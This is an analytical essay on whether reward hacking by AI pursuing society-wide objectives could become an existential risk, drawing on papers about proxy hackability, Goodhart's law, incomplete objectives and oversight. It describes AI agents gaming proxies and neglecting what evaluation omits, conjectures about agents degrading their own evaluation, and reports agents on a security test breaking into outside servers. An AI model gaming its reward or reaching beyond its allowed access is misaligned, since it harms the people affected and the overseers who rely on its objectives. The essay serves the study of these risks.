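# Can reward hacking become an existential risk when AI pursues society-wide goals?

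## What reward hacking is and what would make it existential

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, happens when an AI system scores well on its stated objective but fails to achieve, or damages, what the people who set the objective wanted. Most recorded cases come from games, simulators and software tests and did no harm outside them, although in July 2026 OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an existential catastrophe, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term prospects. The question is whether reward hacking could lead to such a catastrophe if AI systems pursued objectives for a whole society, such as lower emissions, stable prices or higher output.

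Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking could become an existential risk, partly because nobody has evidence at the right scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that even a slightly wrong objective could be catastrophic if the AI system pursuing it seeks power. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and noted that nobody had yet established Bostrom's claim rigorously. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) uses the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that, roughly, almost any goal pursued to the extreme ends in human extinction. The paper points out that earlier studies had shown proxies failing in various ways, but none had worked out which models of the world would be informative enough to test the hypothesis. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in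 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, are less hesitant and hold that a shortcut which looks harmless in a controlled test can grow into a massive failure once a model handles complex real-world tasks. They present this as part of a hypothesis about AI models in general, and no measurement at the scale of a country supports it.

### Rewards, proxies and a boat race

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy (the rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing an action in each state) so that the agent collects more reward in total. The procedure uses only the reward to make these adjustments. The true objective is what the designers wanted, including everything they never wrote down. The reward is the proxy objective,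 a measurable stand-in for the true objective. It is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from the true objective.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent instead learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

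DeepMind (2020) attributed the problem to the points players earn before the finish. Designers often add such "shaping" rewards because an agent learns some tasks more easily if it is rewarded along the way. But unless these rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners they made circling the best way to play. OpenAI called the result harmless and amusing, but drew the more general lesson that people often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they settle for something imperfect that they can easily measure.

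*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacks into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as in the boat race, where the agent's behaviour was valid under the scoring rules. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or gap that lets the agent skip the task. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment. When the environment is an economy rather than a game, the closest equivalent to a software patch is a new law.

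### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues made the idea exact. Write T(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the true objective, and P(π) for its average total under the proxy. The pair of objectives is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy score but lower the true score. If the proxy is unhackable, no change of policy that raises the proxy score can lower the true score.

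Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is not, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. As a rough rule, an omission is tolerable as long as the combined value of everything left out does not exceed the value of any single thing left in. A national objective would leave out many more things than the proxies in this example.

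For a richer set of policies the result is starker. If the agent can randomise freely among its actions, Skalse and colleagues proved, a proxy is unhackable in only two uninteresting cases: either it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score. The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can pick a whole policy at random at the start and then stick to it:

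1. If the two objectives never conflict, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both.
2. Mixing these two, with the best policy chosen with probability λ and the worst otherwise, gives every level of performance in between.
3. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture on the true objective and one mixture on the proxy.
4. If those are different mixtures, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one objective and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
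5. They must then be the same mixture, for every policy, which means that the two objectives agree about everything.

The theorem undermines the hope that a narrow task can be kept apart from broader human values, because a narrow reward treated as a proxy for everything people care about will conflict with those values somewhere. But it does not prove that every AI system will hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", since it counts a proxy as hackable even when the only conflict is a very good policy that scores badly. Training is unlikely to find such a policy. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The definition also sets no minimum loss, so a drop from excellent to good counts just as a collapse does. When the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose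 from, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. The researchers also wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

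*Regressional* Goodhart arises because no proxy tracks its goal exactly. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random error. Anyone who selects for a high M therefore also selects for large errors, and should expect G to be lower than M. For example, a health ministry that rewards the hospitals with last year's lowest death rates will reward some that were lucky as well as some that are good.

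In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Suppose cities with more police have less crime, across the staffing levels tried so far. We can't infer from this how much crime there would be in a city where half the adults are police officers.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, an energy planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then build so many in one area that they change the wind.

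*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people who have their own goals and respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write that British authorities in colonial India "supposedly" offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Of these mechanisms, the regressional kind looks easiest to beat, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because ordinary statistics can correct for the expected error. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Typical actions stay within the range where the proxy works, but optimising too hard takes the system outside it. How much these mechanisms matter depends on optimisation pressure, which is how thoroughly a system searches for and carries out actions that raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart's law especially critical for AI because AI can apply more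 of that pressure.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that in the same simple model, M = G + error, the distribution of the errors determines whether hard optimisation only disappoints or does damage. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are common enough that, among the top-scoring options, a higher M goes with a lower G, so pushing the measure up further makes things worse. The analysis suggests that this strong form of the law may apply to essentially any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm itself modifies. Economies fit that description, but whether the errors in a real economic indicator have such thick tails is an empirical question.

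### Objectives for a whole society

A societal-level objective, such as one for GDP, inflation, infections or global temperature, covers a whole population, economy or environment. The people who trained the boat were outside the game and could switch it off, but the people who set an inflation target live in the economy that the target affects, as does everyone who would have to notice that something had gone wrong.

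There is also no second society to test on. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment. That is sound advice for a household robot, but it is harder to follow for an AI that acts on a whole society. A government pilot in one town can expose plenty of mistakes, but it cannot reproduce effects that appear only nationwide, such as a shift in national prices.

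Feedback is also slow. CLU CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a commentary on inflation forecasting, notes that monetary policy acts with "long and variable lags". A central bank therefore has to set policy using a forecast of inflation one to two years ahead, and such forecasts have proved hard to get right. A mistaken policy can continue for a good while before the figures show the mistake.

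Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, holds that the more a social indicator governs decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. *goodharts law* (2018) observes that authorities who set a target also often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so they can claim success.

Governments have managed inflation, disease and unemployment under all of these conditions for generations, often badly, and civilisation has survived. Anyone who expects a worse outcome from AI has to explain what changes when a machine does the optimising.

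### Poor results, catastrophes and existential catastrophes

A government might direct an AI system to cut the country's reported emissions. If factories move abroad, the national figure falls but the global one does not, which is a poor but ordinary result. If the system cuts energy use so fast that harvests fail and millions starve, the result is a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger from which recovery may still be possible. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Bostrom's older definition likewise includes both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

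Ord counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes, according to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in 1,000, and considers lesser climate catastrophes much more likely. His figure for AI is one in ten, but it concerns a system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals at odds with human flourishing. It is not an estimate of the probability that a badly chosen economic target ends civilisation. The reviewer adds that there is little hard evidence for any such estimate, and that a more sceptical method could reduce Ord's total for all causes from one in six to one in 1,000.

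Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow a test. Extreme climate change might permanently and massively reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer, and a totalitarian regime might take lasting control of the whole world. Analysts worry about such outcomes at least as much as about extinction. Her discussion also shows that if the label depends on how much is eventually lost, someone living just after a worldwide takeover could not be certain it was existential, because the regime might yet fall. Calling a risk existential is therefore a claim about probabilities made in advance, and a large measured loss does not by itself show that the loss will last.

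Reward hacking leads to that kind of loss only if several things go wrong in the same case. If any one of them doesn't, the harm is limited to a poor result or a catastrophe that people can recover from.

- A harmful omission: the proxy leaves out something that society cannot do without.
- Strong optimisation, thorough enough to find and carry out the policies that sacrifice it.
- Wide authority. The system's choices take effect across a society, whether it acts directly or people follow its advice.
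- Spread, from one system, sector or country to others.
- Failure to notice the harm, or to correct it in time.
- Permanence: the damage outlasts every later attempt at repair.

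## Why optimising an incomplete objective can destroy what it leaves out

Optimising an incomplete objective damages what it leaves out when the optimiser can get more of what the objective measures by taking from what it doesn't. Leaving something out does not always damage it, and a school that aims only for good exam results may still serve good lunches. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this trade-off mathematically and identifies when it leads to bad outcomes.

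### A robot with half a list

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as health, income and clean air. The list s gives the amount of each attribute, and U(s) is the person's utility, which rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one always uses resources that could have gone to another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

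The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The robot's proxy objective depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world in small steps, never breaks the constraint, and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, making room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy score would go up, so the process would not have settled. This result doesn't require the robot to be hostile, only that it keeps raising the proxy score whenever it can.

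It can be fine for optimisation to reduce something the objective omits to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if a hospital's budget covers vaccines and potted plants but its objective counts only vaccines, the hospital will stop spending money on plants, and most patients would approve.

Their main theorem therefore asks when optimisation pushes the person's utility below any level u that one cares to name. It requires two things:

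- For every u, the feasible states that are at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so that things become bad before it gets there.

When both conditions hold, the person's utility ends up below u, no matter which attributes the proxy counts or how the robot searches. If the compactness condition fails, a robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without leaving the person's utility permanently below u.

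Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of room spent on an attribute its "sensitivity". Under some technical assumptions, the condition is met if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. People who already have plenty of something gain little from more of it, but the robot keeps supplying it at the expense of things they are running short of.

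### Four goods and a budget of 100

Suppose a government splits a budget of 100 across four goods. True welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each good has diminishing returns. The proxy includes only the first two square roots. The table shows what happens as an optimiser starts from 10/10/40/40 and moves money towards the goods the proxy counts. The last two columns use natural logarithms instead of square roots.

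| Split of the budget | Proxy (roots) | True welfare (roots) | Proxy (logs) | True welfare (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 / 40 / 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| 49 / 49 / 1 / 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 49.99 / 49.99 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.8 | −1.4 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 | no lower bound |

When welfare is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each good, the proxy and true welfare rise together at first because the first two goods were underfunded. Once the split is equal, the proxy keeps rising but welfare falls. Welfare returns to its starting level at 40/40/10/10 and ends about a quarter below it, which is a bad but limited loss.

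Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example, a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

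When each good's value is logarithmic, the last small gains in the proxy come with large losses in true welfare. Moving from 49/49/1/1 to 49.99/49.99/0.01/0.01 raises the proxy by only 0.04 but lowers true welfare by about 9 points. Each further tenfold cut in the two omitted goods lowers welfare by another 4.6 points, with almost no gain in the proxy.

In the square-root version, larger amounts of the first two goods can make up for losing the omitted ones, but in the logarithmic version no amount of the first two can make up for having none of the third. Parks and cinemas are plausibly replaceable in this sense, while food and drinkable water are essential.

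Whether the score has "no lower bound" depends partly on the scale, though. Adding the logarithms of the four amounts ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the amounts, and the product never falls below zero. On the product scale, 50/50/0/0 scores 0, the worst possible value, because one missing good makes the whole product zero. On both scales, losing an essential good is as bad as any outcome in the model can be. Whether that loss means a famine or extinction depends on what the good is and whether people can get it back, which neither scale measures.

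An objective that includes every good can still fail if it gives one of them the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal, which gives a large reward M. The intermediate goal is useful only as a step towards the final one. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives M/20 at the intermediate goal. The agent then gets the most proxy reward per unit of time by staying at the intermediate goal forever. Economic objectives are exposed to this error because output and income are largely means to other things.

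### How the model's robot can be made safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the damage. The simplest is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute exactly where it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. However, the robot may then be unable to improve anything. In the four-good example, the last two goods would stay at 40 each, and the remaining 20 is already split equally between the first two, which is the best split available. Such a robot is also hard to build, because it has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

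Alternatively, the person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees very little, because a robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the safest response to such a wasteful robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it uses whatever it takes from omitted attributes to increase the counted ones. A proxy made of the J most sensitive attributes is then certain to improve matters, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

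The four-good example shows why "close" matters. With square roots and a 10/10/40/40 split, an extra unit of money does twice as much good in either of the first two goods as in either of the last two, so a proxy that counts only the first two is the right one to use until the split reaches 25 each. After that, it does harm. Somebody has to notice and either change the proxy or stop the robot, so the guarantee holds only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to react. If the robot also holds everything fixed except the most and least sensitive attributes, and the person keeps updating which ones those are, the process converges on the best possible state.

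These conditions are hard for a society to meet. Someone has to observe the omitted attributes, know how much each one matters at the margin, and respond before the system has moved too far. The robot must also leave people free to change its objective. A government might manage all this and still have been unable to write a complete objective at the start, because people often recognise a loss when they see it even if they could not have listed it beforehand. Other researchers have tried to bound how much information a safe objective would need. But a central bank waits a year or two to see the effects of its decisions, which would be too slow for supervising a fast optimiser.

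### When the best scores are mostly error

So far we have assumed that the proxy accurately measures the attributes it covers. Real proxies also contain errors, and the damage from optimising them depends on how common very large errors are, as with Goodhart's law.

Developers of language models often train them on a reward that is itself learned from people's ratings of the models' answers. Because this learned reward is imperfect, the developers subtract a penalty when the model strays from the version they started with, which they trust more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether such a penalty is enough to protect true value. As in the simple model of Goodhart's law, they treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the new policy P and the trusted policy Q:

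D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This number is large when the new policy often does things that the old one almost never did.

The answer depends on the tail of the error. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the trusted policy an error larger than t has probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Now take a new policy that behaves just like the trusted one, except that with probability 10/t it picks an action with an error above t. This raises the average score by at least 10:

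- With t = 1,000, the new policy picks an extreme action one time in 100, and the divergence is about 0.15.
- With t = 1,000,000, it does so one time in 100,000, and the divergence is only about 0.0003.

If the errors had an exponential tail instead, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same trick would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. Extreme actions would be so rare under the trusted policy that choosing them even occasionally would be a large departure from it.

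Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy score while its divergence from the trusted policy shrinks towards zero. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy achieves no more of it than the trusted policy did. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that the optimisation was wasted.

The same theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so it could also apply to true losses, which would be worse. If those losses are heavy-tailed, a policy can be almost indistinguishable from a trusted one and still have a terrible average outcome because of a few extreme actions. Such actions are a nuisance in a chatbot that gives one bizarre answer in 100,000, but they might cause serious harm in a system that runs a country's power supply.

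Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty keeps increasing true value. This result can fail without independence, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose only middling options have errors, while very good and very bad options are scored accurately. The highest scores then come mostly from middling options with lucky errors, so selecting hard for high scores brings true value back to average, even though every error is light-tailed.

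*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens when the true goal and the proxy's error are not independent. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although the proxy becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the top options. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, options that are worse for the true goal tend to have larger errors, so selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so the thickness of the tail is not enough to judge the danger.

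*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* offers a rough rule for how closely a measure must track the goal when its errors have thick tails. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and it is hard to think of a social indicator that tracks welfare that closely.

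The available tests of real errors are narrow. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that 1 percent of the time produced the highest-scoring text they found would have a divergence of about 13 from the trusted policy but increase its reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for so much divergence. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and results from a chatbot's reward model are weak evidence about the errors in an economic indicator. Kwa and colleagues also note that heavy tails are common in real-world data.

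One remedy is to cap the reward, which limits how large any error in it can be. But a cap also removes real differences between extreme outcomes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a share-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A capped measure of national welfare would have the same flaw.

### What economists learned about bonuses

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, because both have to turn what they want into terms that someone can carry out. Economists had long studied this problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them.

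Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher may put more time into the basic skills on the test and less into curiosity, creative thinking or clear writing. How strong should the bonus be? In their model, if only the first of two tasks can be measured, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the second task makes more of the same costlier. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If they support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

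In the model, rewarding a task that can be measured can make the whole job worthless if another essential task can't be measured. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Suppose also that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, even if it finishes on time. Then any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into speed, and the job loses all its value. The best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This works because the model assumes that people enjoy a certain amount of work and are willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

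Attention to detail corresponds to the essential goods in the logarithmic example, but the homeowner can protect it by not rewarding speed. A designer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning can't copy this directly, because a system learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. The designer could instead train the system to imitate people, or limit what it may do. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, an employer who can't measure a worker's performance may likewise do better to restrict outside activities than to pay bonuses. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others.

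### AI agents under limited evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the N dimensions according to their weights. These weights depend on λ, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation, rather than what people actually want, drives the agent's behaviour. If people value a dimension at w and the evaluation rewards it at r, its weight is λr + (1 − λ)w. For an unevaluated dimension, r is 0, so the weight is (1 − λ)w.

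Unevaluated dimensions always have the lowest weight relative to their true value, so they get less effort than they should. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation and not a bug that better engineering will remove. Their claims do not all have the same standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents under-invest in unevaluated dimensions, so true value falls short of the best possible | Proved from the paper's assumptions |
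| The share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero as agents get more tools | Proved, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools |
| The resulting distortion grows with the number of tools | Presented as proved, but the proof relies on a step the paper does not establish |
| Better evaluation and better internalised values make each other more useful | Supported by an intuitive argument only |
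| Above some level of capability, agents start to degrade the evaluation itself | Conjecture |
| Around that level, a more capable agent can leave people worse off | Conjecture |

The claim about tools is based on counting dimensions of quality. Each tool adds one (did the agent use it correctly?), and many pairs of tools add another (did it combine them properly?). The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, so evaluators who can do only a fixed amount of work per new tool will fall further behind.

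But the loss can be small even when coverage is low. In a simple case of Wang and Huang's model, all dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, λ is one half, and the evaluation covers a single dimension with r = w. With two dimensions, the agent's work is worth about 5 percent less than the best possible. With 100 dimensions, coverage falls from a half to a hundredth, but the loss also falls, to about 0.5 percent, because the agent puts too much effort into only one dimension and treats the other 99 alike. The proof that agents under-invest shows that some loss exists, but not how large it is.

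Wang and Huang's agent also does less damage than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, because it keeps some of the weight that people put on unevaluated dimensions. If the first bit of effort on each dimension is valuable enough, every dimension gets some. In this model, what the evaluation leaves out is neglected but does not fall to its minimum. The practical question is therefore how much an AI system's behaviour reflects values that nobody is scoring. Wang and Huang propose to estimate this by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

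### Do social goods compete, and does anyone optimise to the limit?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of any attribute always leaves less room for others, but many social goods support each other. Healthy people produce more, and a richer country can afford better hospitals. Both economic models allow for this. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the bonus is higher when tasks support each other, and Wang and Huang note that unevaluated dimensions can benefit from effort spent on related ones. A system that maximised output would have a reason to protect workers' health even if its objective did not include health.

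This protection extends only as far as output requires. It does little for retired people, and it would weaken for everyone if machines did most of the work. Goods that support each other at ordinary levels may also compete when there is little land or energy left to share out. Strict competition between goods is therefore a poor description of most everyday policy, but it fits better when an economy is pushed to its physical limits.

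The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but people, including most policymakers, usually stop earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, and their evidence suggests that weak incentives are normal inside firms. In American fast-food chains, owners of franchised restaurants kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. This fits the theory that firms weaken incentives when important things are hard to measure, although it does not rule out other explanations. Elections, courts and incompetence, among other things, also limit how far governments optimise.

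Stopping early helps most when the omitted good is essential. In the logarithmic example, cutting the last two goods from 40 to 1 each lowers true welfare by 4 points, and cutting them from 1 to 0.01 lowers it by 9 more. An optimiser that stopped at 1 would avoid the second, larger loss. With real essentials, serious harm can begin sooner, since people starve long before the food supply reaches zero. An AI system might also search more thoroughly than a ministry would, but researchers have studied AI agents with control over whole economies only in simulations.

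The model also differs from a society because it has only one person, with one set of preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the question of how to combine many people's preferences to future work. In a country, the objective may leave out the interests of a particular group, such as farmers in a dry region or people too old to work. The person in the model can switch the robot off as soon as her life starts getting worse, but in a country, the people whose lives are still improving may see no reason to switch an AI off.

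## When a misspecified objective leads to catastrophe and not just a poor result

The resource model does not distinguish between a poor result and a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do so in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that, under certain conditions, no one could give a very capable AI system enough information about human preferences to prevent a catastrophe. The amount of information needed depends on two quantities, neither of which the paper measures for a real society.

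The argument is about consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But because the objective doesn't restrict the method, the system can choose one that the designer would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

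*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the danger with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter. The wish is catastrophic because the genie is skilled enough to grant it. An incompetent genie would have left Midas no richer, but unharmed.

### Why incompetence is safe in the model

Marklund and colleagues use two kinds of ignorance to distinguish a catastrophe from a poor result. They assign every outcome a true score between −1 and 1, which the designer cares about and the agent does not know.

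An uninformed *policy* contains no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The best average true score that such a policy can achieve is the "contemporary value", V₀, which represents the world before anyone deployed the AI.

An uninformed *reward function* is an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose the robot is now superintelligent, and an untrained network turns its camera images into scores for it to maximise. The robot would do all it could to produce high-scoring images, and a world that produces them might look nothing like ours. The best average true score from competently pursuing an unrelated objective is the "primordial value", V̄. In the cases Marklund and colleagues consider, this value is close to zero and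 far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call average performance below it catastrophic.

An agent that acts at random can do better than a skilled agent pursuing the wrong objective, because most ways of acting lead to a few ordinary outcomes, while most of the outcomes a skilled agent could reach are bad. Suppose 90 percent of policies lead to an acceptable outcome, but only 1 percent of reachable outcomes are acceptable. An agent that picks a policy at random will reach an acceptable outcome 90 percent of the time. An agent that can reach any of these outcomes, and chooses among them by a standard unrelated to whether they are acceptable, will do so only 1 percent of the time.

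Low capability protects against catastrophe only where clumsy actions achieve little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes accidents in which a system carries out its task effectively from accidents caused by poor execution. An AI with direct control of a country's circuit breakers could cause plenty of harm by carrying out its task badly. Marklund and colleagues describe a different danger, which grows as the system becomes more capable.

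### How much information a safe objective needs

The agent in their main theorem is as capable as an agent can be. It knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The designer has to fix the proxy beforehand, without knowing what will turn out to be possible. Write I for the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true objective. If the agent's average performance is to reach the threshold, then

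I ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ b)

Here p is the "attainability" of the easiest outcome to reach. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that the designer thinks possible. The base value b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The function d is the KL divergence again, this time between two biased coins:

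d(V† ‖ b) = V† log₂(V† / b) + (1 − V†) log₂[(1 − V†) / (1 − b)]

Roughly, d measures how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer has to pick out. The designer needs a safe outcome for each way the world might be, because any single one will probably turn out to be impossible.

A simple case from the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Take a threshold of 0.5, a base value of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. (In this case the primordial value can serve as the base value by itself.)

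1. Each outcome is either safe, with a score of 1, or unsafe, with a score of 0. One in a hundred is safe.
2. Deal the outcomes at random into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which.
3. The agent finds out which group is attainable and goes for the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.
4. The proxy therefore has to put a safe outcome at the top of a typical group. By luck alone, it would do so one time in a hundred. Doing so half the time takes about 2.33 bits of information about which outcomes in that group are safe.
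5. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designer has to supply this amount a million times.

The total is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is roughly the size of a short novel in plain text and not prohibitive. The table shows how the requirement changes when the threshold stays at 0.5.

| Base value | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 290 bytes |
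| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 705 kilobytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Unless safe outcomes are extremely rare, the requirement depends far more on how hard outcomes are to attain than on how rare safe ones are. Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by a thousand, whereas making safe outcomes 10,000 times rarer multiplies it by only about four.

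File sizes can also be misleading here, because the bound counts only information about what people want. Someone who compares two answers and picks the better one supplies at most one bit. At an attainability of one in a million, a designer relying on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, which a rich company might manage. At one in a billion, the designer would need at least 2.3 billion.

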